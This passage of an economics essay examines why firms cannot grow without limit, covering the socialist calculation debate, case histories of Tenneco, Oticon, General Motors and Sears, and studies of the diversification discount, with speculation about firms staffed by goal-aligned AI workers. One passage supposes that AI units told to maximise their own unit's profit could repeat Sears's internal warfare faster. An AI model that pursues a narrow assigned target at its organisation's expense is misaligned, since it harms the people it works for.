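Even if everyone understands one another perfectly, somebody has to decide what each division should make. Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners cannot do this efficiently. If the state owns all the machinery and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so the planners have no market prices for them.

Klein (1996) stresses in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* that this problem would remain even if everyone worked as hard for the planners as for themselves, because the planners would still not know what to tell them to do.

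Murray Rothbard extended the argument to companies in 1962. A firm that makes steel and uses it in engines can charge its engine division what outsiders pay for the same steel. If the firm becomes the only maker and user of that steel, the outside price disappears. The firm's accountants can no longer tell whether the steel division makes a profit, so head office doesn't know whether to expand it. Rothbard concluded that no firm could survive as the sole producer and user of a capital good (something used to produce other goods), and that "One Big Firm" owning the whole economy was impossible.

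The argument limits how large a firm can get but doesn't make growth below that limit more expensive. Rothbard thought a single outside producer of the steel would be enough to provide a price. He and Mises likewise argued that the Soviet Union survived because its planners could look up prices in the rest of the world. Klein also quotes the economist Richard Ericson, who held that the Soviet system was most effective at catching up, when it had a working model to copy, and that its leaders could not know whether a success had been worth its cost.

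Rothbard's conclusion looks too strong when only one price is missing. Because of asset specificity, firms have the most reason to merge where outside markets are thin. A car company that designs a special part for its own engine has no market price for the part, but it can add up the market prices of the metal, labour and machine time. Klein agrees that large firms often arise where outside markets work badly, but replies that they still need some outside prices. The difficulty should become serious only when the metal and machine time no longer have market prices either.

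### Can the firm calculate the prices itself?

Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by proposing that planners find prices by trial and error. Suppose a firm has 100 tonnes of an alloy that nobody else makes or uses. An extra tonne is worth 20 − 0.1x to the engine division when it already has x tonnes, and 16 − 0.1y to the tool division when it has y. Head office announces a price and asks how much each division wants:

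- At a price of 10, they ask for 100 and 60 tonnes, which is too much.
- At a price of 15, they ask for 50 and 10 tonnes, which leaves 40 unused.
- At a price of 13, they ask for 70 and 30 tonnes, which uses up the supply.

At a price of 13, the last tonne is worth the same in both divisions, so the firm cannot gain by moving alloy between them. It has found the right price without an outside market. In 1965 Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations "in less than a second".

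Goal-aligned AI workers would make this method more reliable. A human division head might try to lower the price by understating his division's needs, but an AI that cared only about the firm would report them honestly. More computation would let the firm use the method for millions of goods at once, and shared memory would keep the divisions' estimates up to date.

But somebody has to know the two formulas to use the method. Friedrich Hayek raised this objection in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty lorry or some surplus stock, and the people who have it often cannot put it into a report. Hayek concluded that they should make the decisions themselves.

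Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case, because it can turn more of this knowledge into data and lets a centre process more data at once. In their model, if headquarters can handle only half of its units' information, the gain from coordination must be twice as large to guarantee that central ownership is better. They see Walmart as an early example. From 1987 the company linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock.

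Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model depends partly on motives because, as in Grossman and Hart's model, local managers invest less when headquarters owns everything. Goal-aligned AI workers would not invest less for that reason, so the case for centralising would be stronger than the model implies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits that would remain in an economy run entirely by AI. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, and nobody can plan for every situation in advance.

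Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move out from headquarters. Staff at a franchise's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI gives a café owner those marketing and supply-chain skills, he may no longer need headquarters. So AI, which makes central control easier, could also make it less valuable, as Coase said of the telephone.

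Both sides' points about moving knowledge apply only to facts that someone already knows. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads Hayek as concerned with how markets create information as well as how they use it. Mises similarly objected that Lange's planners could imitate the manager of an existing business but not the speculators and investors who decide which businesses should exist.

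Suppose an inventor outside the firm believes the alloy would make a better medical implant, and would pay 25 a tonne for 10 tonnes. That use would be worth 250, while taking the alloy from engines and tools would cost the firm only about 133. Lange's procedure would not identify this use, because neither division's formula includes the implant. In a market, the inventor only has to buy the alloy at 13 a tonne and find out whether he is right.

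A large firm can run experiments too. Its AI workers could suggest thousands of new uses, simulate them and try the best ones on real customers, whose purchases would still show what they wanted. More computation would improve the suggestions, but the firm could not be certain how patients would do with an implant that nobody had made.

The harder problem is deciding which experiments to fund. If each investor has a 10% chance of backing an unusual idea, the chance that at least one of ten independent investors backs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With ten copies of one AI that all reach the same verdict, the chance is still 10%. Independent investors will also fund more bad ideas. A firm that fills every post with copies of its best decision-maker avoids those extra bad ideas, but it loses most of its chances to discover that this decision-maker was wrong.

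The firm could avoid some of this by training its AI workers differently, giving each a separate budget, and letting them bid for materials and back projects that head office considers foolish. They could all want the firm to succeed and still disagree about how. Those whose projects sold well would receive larger budgets. But the bids would reveal something new only if head office left the budgets alone even when it was sure the money was being wasted, so it would direct rather little of the economy, even though the firm owned all of it.

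## Case histories of acquisitions, divisions and internal markets

Several firms have tried to let their units run themselves while keeping the right to overrule them. Tenneco promised independence to an oil company it had bought. Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, replaced its departments with projects that employees chose. General Motors ran powerful car divisions under one head office, and the retailer Sears Holdings split itself into units with separate profit accounts. Each plan led to conflict, but only some of the conflicts came from employees pursuing their own aims.

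Cases like these tend to attract attention because something went wrong. Suppose 100 firms promise to leave a unit alone, and 90 succeed. If writers study eight of the ten failures and only four of the successes, two-thirds of the published cases will be failures. Four histories therefore can show how such plans fail, but not how often. Even then, each of these firms had other troubles at the same time, and nobody knows how it would have done under a different plan.

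### Tenneco and Houston Oil

In late 1980 Tenneco, the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, a small company with a reputation for aggressive exploration. According to Williamson, who takes the story from a 1982 press report, Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees and annual sales of more than $15 billion, while Houston Oil had 1,200 employees and sales of $383 million.

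Much of an exploration company's value lies in people who know where to drill, and they can leave. Tenneco therefore agreed to keep Houston Oil intact as an independent subsidiary. It also offered the exploration staff salaries, bonuses and benefits that other Tenneco employees did not get.

Houston Oil's staff complained that Tenneco took too long to settle the details of their pay. Tenneco's vice president for administration said the company had to "ensure internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone. Meanwhile, independent oil producers were offering stock options, production bonuses and a share of the royalties from any oil the staff discovered. By October 1981 Houston Oil had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its explorationists (the specialists who look for oil) and 19% of its production staff. Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

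Demands for equal treatment can make it expensive for a large buyer to reward the employees of a company it acquires. By a rough calculation, a special bonus of $10,000 for each of Houston Oil's employees would have cost $12 million, but giving the same bonus to everyone at Tenneco would have cost about $1 billion. An independent Houston Oil could have paid the bonus without anyone at Tenneco asking for it too.

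The oil boom is a rival explanation, because the price of oil had more than doubled since 1978 and small producers wanted experienced people. Williamson's source says that the major oil companies generally would not or could not match the small producers' offers. This supports his view that large firms struggle to pay as small ones do, but it also suggests that Houston Oil might have lost people even without a merger. Williamson gives no earlier departure rate for comparison. If 15% of the explorationists would have left anyway, the merger explains only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

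The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Tenneco later sold its oil company, which brought in 22% of its revenue, for about $7.3 billion. This does not settle the matter, because a large conglomerate can have many reasons for such a sale.

Other companies avoided the problem by buying only part of a small firm. In 1982 Ramtek, which made computer peripherals, invested $2 million in Digital Productions to get graphics software written. Williamson quotes a magazine report of 140 such arrangements in 1983, up from 30 in 1980. General Motors bought 11% of Teknowledge, an early artificial intelligence company, and said that buying it outright would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". An investor with 11% of the shares does not impose its own pay scale on the firm, but it also has little power to intervene when that would help.

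Pay and status explain nearly everything in Williamson's account of Houston Oil. A goal-aligned AI explorer would not leave to earn a royalty elsewhere, and its colleagues in other parts of the group would not resent what it received.

### Oticon's internal market

Oticon tried to turn its own headquarters into something like a market, which went further than leaving a subsidiary alone. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, explains that the company was in serious trouble. Its share of the hearing-aid market had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987, as customers moved from behind-the-ear hearing aids to in-the-ear ones. Oticon's managers and engineers had expected in-the-ear aids to fail.

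Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988. For about a year he concentrated decisions in his own hands, approving even trivial expenses while he cut costs. Then he did the reverse. In August 1991 he moved the headquarters into a building with no private offices or fixed desks, and introduced what he called the "spaghetti organization". It worked as follows:

1. Any employee could propose a project.
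2. A committee made up of Kolind and the heads of development, marketing and support decided whether to approve it. The project had to fit Oticon's business and earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. A project that cost 100 at the start and paid out only at the end of the third year therefore had to bring in more than 220.
3. The project leader advertised for staff on an electronic noticeboard, negotiated their pay and ran the project as he liked.
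4. Employees chose which projects to join. At first, Kolind required everyone to have at least three jobs, two of them outside their own specialty.
5. The committee reviewed each project every three months.

Kolind also let employees buy shares in the company, and more than half of them did.

The early results were impressive. Teams revived work on in-the-ear devices that Oticon had begun in 1979 and then neglected. Development time halved, and by 1993 half of the company's sales came from products no more than three years old. The profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994.

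But the committee had kept all its powers and used them often. It stopped or restaffed projects it had already approved when technology moved on, when a project took an unexpected direction or when the original idea began to look poor. Kolind seems to have believed that he and the committee often knew more than the project teams about what would succeed, and that a flexible company had to be able to change course. Employees had heard that they were working in a free market. At a 1995 meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", they complained that management interrupted projects for no clear reason and that Oticon was much better at starting projects than at finishing them.

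From 1996 the company retreated. It grouped projects under three business teams, and a new central body began to appoint project leaders and suggest many of the projects. The noticeboard disappeared, and project leaders lost some of their freedom to set pay. Managers also began to examine ideas more carefully before approving them, and stopped intervening afterwards.

Foss concludes that Oticon's internal market failed mainly because management could not, or would not, commit itself to leaving projects alone. Unlike entrepreneurs, project leaders could continue a project only as long as management allowed it. He adds that a flat organisation like Oticon, with no managers between the chief executive and the projects, may increase the temptation to intervene. In a tall hierarchy, a chief executive who overrules a project also overrules every manager in between, and he usually knows too little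 about the project to want to intervene.

Foss considers several other explanations, and the most serious is poor coordination. About 70 projects ran at once, but the company kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Nobody added up how much time each employee had promised, and project leaders poached one another's staff. If a project needs five specialists for a year and each has a 10% chance of leaving for something more attractive, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Foss gives this explanation less weight because he thinks a simple limit on the number of projects per person could have solved the problem without a reorganisation. He also found that some teams withheld knowledge because they were competing for resources, and that teams lobbied the committee. The company's head of personnel considered the lobbying a fairly minor problem.

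Foss's method leaves room for doubt. Few employees from 1991 were still at Oticon, so he relied on earlier studies and press articles, and interviewed only Kolind and the head of personnel. He also says that he set out to develop one interpretation. *Untangling spaghetti* (2014), a teaching case from the Swiss business school IMD, gives a different one. It describes the spaghetti organisation as successful for almost two decades, until growth made it too fragmented and expensive, and attributes the redesign to a failed product launch and a new president. Such a long success seems hard to reconcile with a retreat in 1996. Perhaps the company kept enough of the original system after that to need reforming again, in which case Foss's account explains only the first reform.

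The financial results don't show that either system was better:

| Year | Revenue (million kroner) | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, when the internal market began | 477 | 1.8% |
| 1995, just before the retreat | 940 | 12.4% |
| 1999, under the new structure | 1,884 | 17.9% |

Revenue roughly doubled in the four years before the retreat and doubled again in the four years after it. The later products mostly developed ideas from the earlier period, and Oticon was also acquiring other companies, so the new structure may have contributed little to the second doubling. Foss concedes that a few years of disorder may have been worthwhile because they disrupted a rigid company.

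The committee apparently intervened because of a difference in judgement, and there is no sign that its members were pursuing private benefits. A committee supervising goal-aligned AI workers would still stop projects and sometimes be wrong, but the workers would respond differently. Oticon's employees lost motivation after an interruption, partly because they valued their freedom and their own ideas. An AI that cared only about Oticon's success would move to the next project and work just as hard, though the company would still lose whatever it had spent on the abandoned one.

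### General Motors and the copper-cooled engine

General Motors is the classic success of the multidivisional form. Its share of the American car market rose from about 12% in 1921 to more than 40% twenty years later. In the plan of organisation he wrote for the company around 1920, Alfred Sloan stated that nothing should limit the responsibility of the executive in charge of each operation, but also that some central functions were essential. In his memoir *My Years with General Motors* (1964), he admitted that these two principles contradicted each other and called the contradiction the central issue.

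The contradiction soon caused a dispute over an engine. Charles Kettering, who ran the company's research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, had designed an engine cooled by air passing over copper fins. It needed no radiator or water that could freeze, and it was expected to be light and cheap. Pierre du Pont, then president of General Motors, was enthusiastic. In 1921 he and his executive committee decided that the Chevrolet and Oakland divisions would build cars around it.

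The division managers had doubts. They would have to manufacture the engine in quantity and be responsible for the results, but Kettering's laboratory controlled the design. The first cars performed badly when Oakland tested them late in 1921, and Oakland's manager said the design needed at least six more months of work. Kettering thought the divisions were resisting a good engine. Du Pont and the committee backed him and shifted their attention to Chevrolet. Sloan was less sure and had Chevrolet keep developing its ordinary water-cooled car in case the new one failed.

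Chevrolet showed the copper-cooled car in January 1923. It built 759, of which only about 100 reached ordinary customers, and recalled them that summer. Kettering offered to resign. Sloan, who had just become president, persuaded him to stay and told him the company could not force the divisions to build something they did not believe in. Later that year Sloan set up a general technical committee, where Kettering's staff and the divisions' chief engineers met regularly.

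People still disagree about what went wrong. Engineers from the car divisions reported that the engine lost power when it was hot, which suggests a bad design, but they worked for the divisions that didn't want it. The historian Stuart Leslie argued in a 1979 article, *Charles F. Kettering and the Copper-Cooled Engine*, that poor cooperation between research and production caused much of the failure. In his memoir, the best-known account, Sloan presents the story as a lesson in favour of the system he went on to build.

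Careers and pride made the quarrel worse, but the two sides also knew different things. Kettering had seen the engine run in his laboratory, while the divisions knew what happened when ordinary workers built thousands of engines. Suppose success would earn the company 100 and failure would cost it 60. If Kettering puts the chance of success at 80%, he expects a gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. If a division manager puts it at 30%, he expects a loss of 12. They would disagree even if both cared only about the company's profit.

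Suppose that a trial costing 5 would show whether the engine works in mass production. Kettering would expect 80 − 5 = 75 from running the trial and going ahead only if it succeeds. The division manager would expect 30 − 5 = 25. Each does better with the trial than with his own preferred decision, so two goal-aligned AIs in their places would run it and accept the result. Sloan did nearly this when he had Chevrolet keep the water-cooled car going as insurance, but the process took two years, partly because each side had reason to suspect the other's tests.

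### Who made strategy at General Motors

In the usual theory of the multidivisional firm, head office decides strategy and the divisions carry it out. Williamson and the historian Alfred Chandler credited the form's success to this separation. In *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* (2001), Robert Freeland argues from company records that General Motors deliberately violated this separation for most of its history.

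Sloan gave General Motors' division managers a say in strategy through committees. He needed their cooperation, and managers who had helped make a plan were more likely to carry it out energetically. The du Pont interests, who owned a large block of shares, worried that these managers would spend shareholders' money on their own divisions. The structure shifted back and forth as the two sides argued. Freeland finds that General Motors came closest to the textbook multidivisional form after a reorganisation in 1958, and that this damaged cooperation and contributed to the company's decline.

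His evidence is strongest on the arguments, because he could read what executives wrote to one another. The link to the company's decline is weaker, because General Motors also faced growing competition from imports and often had bad relations with its workers. It might have done no better against Toyota with a different committee structure.

If Freeland is right, division managers influenced strategy both because they had useful knowledge about their factories and customers and because they could withhold effort if head office ignored them. Goal-aligned AI managers would still have the knowledge, so a sensible head office would still consult them. But it would not need their consent, because it could overrule them without losing their effort. The du Ponts' worry would disappear too, provided each AI cared about General Motors rather than its own division.

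The company also sold its cars through independent dealers rather than owning the showrooms. Williamson traces this to the trade-in, in which a customer hands over an old car as part of the price of a new one. A salesman who offers too much for the old car loses money on resale, and one who offers too little loses the sale. Sloan said managers in large companies lacked the knack for such trading. Williamson thinks they lacked the incentive, because a salaried manager keeps little of the profit from a good bargain and can escape a run of bad ones by finding another job. If Williamson is right, a carmaker with goal-aligned AI salesmen could own its showrooms without losing anything. If Sloan was right, the AIs would also need to be good at judging used cars.

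### Sears Holdings

Edward Lampert, a hedge fund manager, bought the discount chain Kmart out of bankruptcy in 2003 and used it to buy Sears two years later. In January 2008, the combined company announced that it would divide itself into five types of unit (Chain Store Age, *Sears Holdings confirms restructuring plans*, 2008). Some units sold a type of product, such as appliances or clothing. Others ran the company's brands, its property, its online business, or support services such as marketing and finance.

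Sears Holdings announced that every unit would have its own leader, a group of senior executives to advise and oversee it, and a separate internal profit and loss statement. Lampert said that central management had been essential for controlling costs after the merger, but that it was now time to give the units more autonomy and "create greater ownership". This is close to the reasoning behind selective intervention, except that Lampert was dividing an existing firm.

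Outsiders doubted the reorganization from the start. Analysts told the Daily Herald that other retailers were trying to present a single, cohesive image. RetailWire's *Sears to Reorganize and Then What?* suggested that the real purpose might be to make parts of the company easier to sell. Sears later parted with several well-known brands, including Lands' End and Craftsman, though that does not prove Lampert planned it in 2008.

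The fullest account of what followed is Mina Kimes's 2013 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles*, for which she interviewed more than forty former executives. Executives' bonuses depended on their own units' results, and the units began to work against one another. The clothing unit cut its sales staff, expecting employees from other departments to help its customers. Units fought over space in the weekly advertising circular. The Craftsman tool unit dropped the idea of a tool with a battery from DieHard, another Sears brand, because it would have had to pay royalties to the DieHard unit.

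The best example is Kenmore, Sears's own brand of appliances. The appliance unit had to pay the Kenmore unit a fee on each sale, so it gave better positions in the shops to outside brands such as LG. Suppose an LG refrigerator earns the appliance unit 60. A Kenmore refrigerator earns Sears 80, but 30 goes to the Kenmore unit as a fee, leaving the appliance unit with 50. The appliance unit therefore promotes LG, and Sears earns 20 less on each customer diverted from Kenmore. With a fee below 20, the appliance unit would promote Kenmore, but the Kenmore unit would look less profitable.

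The fee is a transfer price. Even an AI with no interest in a bonus would promote LG if it were told to maximise the appliance unit's profit. It would promote Kenmore if it were told to maximise the profit of Sears as a whole, as long as it knew that the fee stayed within the company. To remove the conflict, Sears would have had to change the goal as well as the staff.

Lampert's plan also differs from the merger argument, which starts with firms that already earn something on their own. The clothing and appliance departments of a shop had never been separate firms. They shared a building, a name and customers, and each had always benefited from what the others did. When Lampert told them to behave like independent businesses, he removed existing cooperation. The failure is evidence against breaking a shop into rival units, but weaker evidence on whether to leave an acquired company alone.

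It is hard to tell how much the reorganisation contributed to the company's collapse. Fortune (2014) reported that revenue had fallen every year since 2005, so the decline began before the units existed. It also described a demoralised sales force and shops in which Sears had invested nothing for years. In Sears Holdings' *Letter from the Chairman* (2009), Lampert openly defended low spending, arguing that competitors had built too many shops and that investment without a reasonable return would destroy value. The state of the shops may have driven customers away regardless of the conflict between units. Low spending may also have made that conflict worse, because the units were competing for less money.

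Lampert blamed outside conditions for Sears's troubles. His 2009 letter pointed to the financial crisis, in which several other retailers went out of business. According to Fortune (2016), he later called it unfair to judge Sears without acknowledging how much the industry had changed. The recession and online shopping certainly hurt department stores, but they cannot explain all of Sears's troubles. Fortune reported that competitors' sales were growing in the area around the Chicago flagship shop that Sears decided to close in 2014.

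Kimes's witnesses also had reasons to be critical, since they had left the company, some of them unwillingly. But their stories fit the company's announced incentives, which makes them easier to believe. Sears Holdings' *Letter from the Chairman* (2011) conceded that financial results remained "at unacceptable levels" three years into the new structure. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2018. RetailWire's *Where Did Edward Lampert Go Wrong with Sears?* (2026) counted five Sears shops left in the United States by January 2026. The merged company had started with more than 3,400 Sears and Kmart shops.

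### Pay, knowledge and targets

The table groups the conflicts in the four firms roughly by cause, though several had more than one. Its last column assumes that the AI workers really share the goal of the whole firm.

| Conflict | Main cause | With goal-aligned AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Houston Oil's staff leave for better offers, while Tenneco insists on equal pay rules | Pay and status | Disappears |
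| Oticon's committee stops projects it had approved | Different judgements about the projects | Continues, but without discouraging the workers |
| Oticon's projects poach staff and withhold knowledge | Separate targets, and nobody tracking people's time | Withholding ends; clashes over staff need better records |
| Kettering and the car divisions disagree about the engine | Different information, made worse by careers and pride | Shrinks to a disagreement that a trial can settle |
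| General Motors' division managers want a say in strategy | Status, and knowledge that head office lacks | Head office still needs the knowledge, but not their consent |
| Sears's units take sales and staff time from one another | Separate profit targets, backed by bonuses | Disappears only if the firm also abandons the separate targets |

Only the Tenneco dispute was almost entirely about what employees wanted for themselves. At Oticon and General Motors, the people in charge intervened because they believed they knew better, and at General Motors they were probably wrong about the engine. Loyal staff would have reduced the damage from those mistakes, because nobody would have sulked, resigned or hidden a test result.

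Sears is the case a firm with AI workers could most easily repeat, by telling each AI to raise its own unit's profit. Human managers at Sears had some reason to hold back, such as friendships with colleagues or concern for the company's reputation. An AI that pursued its unit's profit more single-mindedly could do the same damage faster.

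## Statistical studies of large and diversified firms

Researchers rarely find that large firms simply do worse than small ones, even if size has costs. Coase's rule may explain why. A firm stops growing when further growth no longer raises its profit, so the firms that become large are the ones that manage size well. They may earn profits similar to those of small firms even if size is expensive, so researchers have to measure its costs indirectly.

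### Four costs in 784 manufacturers

The most direct attempt is a doctoral thesis that its author summarised as an article. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) takes four costs of size from a 1975 book by Williamson. Employees of a large firm feel less committed because they cannot see what their work contributes. Senior managers lose touch with the market and the lower ranks. Pay depends more on tenure and position than on merit. Messages become distorted as they pass between layers of management.

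Canbäck collected data on 784 American manufacturers with sales of more than $500 million in 1998. Costs such as staff alienation do not appear in company accounts, so he chose an indicator for each one. He then estimated how the four costs, together with economies of scale and the form of organisation, affected each firm's profitability and its growth over five years.

| Cost | Indicator | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
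|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak commitment | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Isolated managers | Age of the company; officers' average years with it | 638; 163 | −0.61* | −0.47 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.38* |
| Distorted messages | Layers of management | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely firms differ. A firm whose managers were one standard deviation more isolated than average grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly. Economies of scale, by contrast, raised profitability by 0.48 standard deviations, which helps explain why large firms do not look obviously worse than small ones.

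Canbäck concludes that the first three costs harm performance and that the evidence on distorted messages is inconclusive. But only the two effects marked with an asterisk are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The indicators are too rough to support a conclusion about a firm staffed by goal-aligned AI workers, although the results seem encouraging for one. Commitment and incentives depend on what employees want, and Williamson blamed managers' isolation partly on their pursuit of personal benefits. Only the fourth cost is purely about information, and it had no clear effect.

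A large firm may pay more because its staff are unhappy, or because it hires more skilled people. Only 52 of the 146 labour-cost figures were for 1998, and Canbäck estimated the others from earlier years. Old companies often make products for which demand has stopped growing, so they would grow slowly even under excellent managers. Research spending is a strange indicator, which Canbäck justifies by reasoning that many people contribute to a research project, so it is hard to reward each of them fairly. But accountants subtract research spending from this year's profit, and the benefits may arrive years later. Even a company with perfect incentives would therefore look less profitable in a year when it spent heavily on research.

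Canbäck measured how many layers a message passes through (h in Williamson's control-loss model), but not how much of it is lost each time it changes hands (which depends on α). The firms also varied too little in their number of layers for a good test, with an average of 7.9 and a standard deviation of only 0.8, and that number depended almost entirely on the number of employees. His inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that distortion is harmless.

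### What investors pay for a conglomerate

Another approach uses share prices. If conglomerates practised selective intervention successfully, each would be worth at least as much as its businesses would be worth apart. Berger and Ofek tested this in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995) by estimating what each division of a diversified firm would be worth on its own.

Suppose a firm has two divisions, each with sales of 100. Specialised firms in the first division's industry are typically worth 1.5 times their sales, and those in the second division's industry 0.5 times. As separate firms, the divisions should then be worth 150 + 50 = 200. If the stock market values the whole firm at 172, the firm trades at a 14% discount.

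Berger and Ofek found an average discount of 13% to 15% for diversified American firms between 1986 and 1991. The discount was smaller when a firm's divisions belonged to the same broad industry. They attributed part of the loss to excessive investment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones. In *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, Graham, Lemmon and Wolf note that the standard methods implied a total loss of more than $800 billion in 1995 among the firms that traded at a discount.

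A discount means that conglomerates are worth less than specialised firms, but becoming conglomerates may not have caused the difference. According to a CFA Institute digest (2002) of a paper by Graham and colleagues, the typical business that conglomerates bought was already trading well below its industry benchmark before the merger.

Suppose a buyer is worth 100, the same as similar companies in its industry. It acquires a company worth 80 in an industry where similar companies are worth 100. The merged firm is worth 180 and its benchmark is 200, so the merger appears to have destroyed 10% of the firm's value, although it did not change the value of either business. Villalonga (2004) reports in *Diversification Discount or Premium?* that this effect accounted for half or more of the discount in Graham and colleagues' study.

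The buyers may have been weak too. Villalonga cites her own earlier work and a 2002 paper by Jose Campa and Simi Kedia, which found that firms traded at a discount before they diversified. This would make sense if companies diversify when their main business is in decline. Once researchers correct for how diversifying firms differ from others, the discount disappears or becomes a premium. The correction depends on data about how the firms differed beforehand, and a firm may diversify for reasons that no database records.

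Villalonga then questioned whether the discount existed at all. Berger and Ofek, like most researchers, had used the business segments that companies report in their accounts. Companies had to report a segment separately only if it made up at least 10% of their sales, assets or profits, and managers had considerable freedom in grouping their activities. Villalonga matched the accounts to a census of American workplaces from 1989 to 1996. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but operated in 7.9 industries, and one operated in 133. Of the firms in her sample, 43% looked specialised in their accounts but diversified in the census. Earlier studies had used many such firms as examples of specialised businesses.

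She measured value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The average q in her sample was 1.8. Diversified firms traded at a discount of 0.18 when she used the reported segments, but the same firms traded at a premium of 0.28 when she used the census data.

Villalonga suggests two explanations. Investors may dislike combinations of unrelated businesses but like combinations of related ones. The census counts related businesses separately, while the accounts often merge them. Or diversified firms may report their segments in a way that makes them look like poor performers.

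Her premium is also sensitive to which firms are included. Truly specialised firms were so rare that for a third of her census benchmarks she had to use the average for an entire sector of the economy, such as manufacturing. When she left out firms that needed such a benchmark, the premium fell to 0.18. Among firms that operated only in manufacturing, it was not statistically different from zero.

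A more recent criticism, made by Hund, Monk and Tice in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, is that diversified firms tend to be large and old, while the specialised firms they are compared with are small and young. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old firms in general, so the comparison produces a discount even if diversification does no harm.

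In *Does diversification destroy value?*, Owen Lamont and Christopher Polk defended the view that diversification does harm. They studied changes in diversity that firms had not chosen. By their measure, a company that makes steel and runs television stations becomes more diverse when television firms everywhere start to invest heavily, even if the company itself does nothing. They found that such changes lowered the value of diversified firms, and that measurement error did not explain the result. The weakness of firms that choose to diversify does not explain it either, because these companies had not chosen the change.

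The original estimate of 13% to 15% is therefore almost certainly too high, and the average effect of diversification could be close to zero. Lamont and Polk's result suggests that diversification still has a cost when divisions need very different amounts of investment.

### Where head office sends the money

If having dissimilar divisions hurts a firm, the reason may be that head office gives money to the wrong ones. Comparing divisions' budgets makes this hard to test, because a division with a large budget may simply have good projects. Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) avoided this problem by studying the fall in oil prices in 1986. Oil companies suddenly had less cash, but that did not change the prospects of their subsidiaries in other industries.

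The oil companies cut investment in those subsidiaries, compared with other firms in the same industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. The companies may have wasted money on weak units while oil was expensive and stopped when they could no longer afford it. Or they may have had to give up good projects because borrowing would have cost too much.

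Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed both. He found that most of these firms had plenty of cash, that few behaved as though they were short of it, and that the fall in oil income had no significant effect on investment elsewhere in the company. The study also depends on a single event in one industry.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, used a broader sample of diversified American firms from 1979 to 1993. They predicted that if divisions have similar resources and opportunities, money will move from poor prospects to good ones. If the divisions are very different, money can flow towards the least efficient. They found that, as predicted, firms misallocated more investment when their divisions' opportunities differed more, and that firms with more misallocation traded at larger discounts. The average discount was 9.6%, according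 to the NBER's digest of the paper, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*. These results rely on the reported segments that Villalonga criticised.

Their explanation is rivalry between divisions. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a strong division earns 1 for each unit of its budget and a weak division earns 0.5. The two divisions later bargain over their combined earnings and split them equally. The strong division can avoid this split by choosing a protected project, which earns only 0.6 per unit but which the weak division cannot claim. Each division then keeps its own earnings.

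If the strong division has a budget of 10 and the weak one has 2, the better project gives the strong division half of (10 + 1), or 5.5. The protected project gives it 6, so the strong division chooses the protected project. If head office moves 2 units of budget to the weak division, the better project gives the strong division half of (8 + 2), or 5, and the protected project gives it only 4.8.

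| Managers | Strong division's budget | Weak division's budget | Strong division chooses | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want their own division to gain | 10 | 2 | Protected project | 7 |
| Want their own division to gain | 8 | 4 | Better project | 10 |
| Want the firm to gain | 12 | 0 | Better project | 12 |

In the first two rows, giving money to the weak division is the better of the two choices because it keeps the strong division cooperative. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the weak division gets a similar subsidy because the chief executive uses investment to appease its manager. Neither reason applies if the managers are goal-aligned AIs, so the firm can put its whole budget where it earns most.

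Yet the same statistics would also fit a firm where nobody was selfish. An executive who knows steel may honestly misjudge a television project, and the more the divisions differ, the more often she will have to judge unfamiliar projects. Rajan and colleagues found that poor investment is more common in firms with dissimilar divisions, but their results cannot show how much of this is due to rivalry.

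### Powerful managers and sudden cash

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) examines motives more closely, using the internal accounts of one multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. The accounts show what each of its 20 business units planned to invest and what it actually invested over five years.

During that time, head office sold shares it held in other companies and received eight large, unexpected sums of cash. The business units had not owned the shares and had submitted their budgets without counting on the money. Glaser and colleagues could therefore study who benefited when the company suddenly had more to spend.

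They scored the units' managers on power and connections. One score depended on how long a manager had worked at the firm and whether he had worked alongside people who later joined its executive board. Another depended on what he had in common with the chief executive, such as a native language or a university. Other scores came from survey questions, such as whether he had lunch with the head of his division.

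After a windfall, more powerful managers increased their units' investment about 40% more than less powerful ones. Power had no detectable effect on planned budgets, which went through a long formal procedure. Windfall decisions were quicker and left more room for favours. Nearly all the units had asked for more than they needed. They spent less than their approved budget more than four-fifths of the time, so they had approved plans to point to when cash arrived.

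A favoured manager might also be a better one, but Glaser and colleagues found no sign that the managers' scores merely reflected ability. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units performed worse afterwards. This is better evidence than the comparisons between firms, because the researchers could hold the company and its chief executive constant. But it comes from one company, and fewer than half of the unit managers answered the survey.

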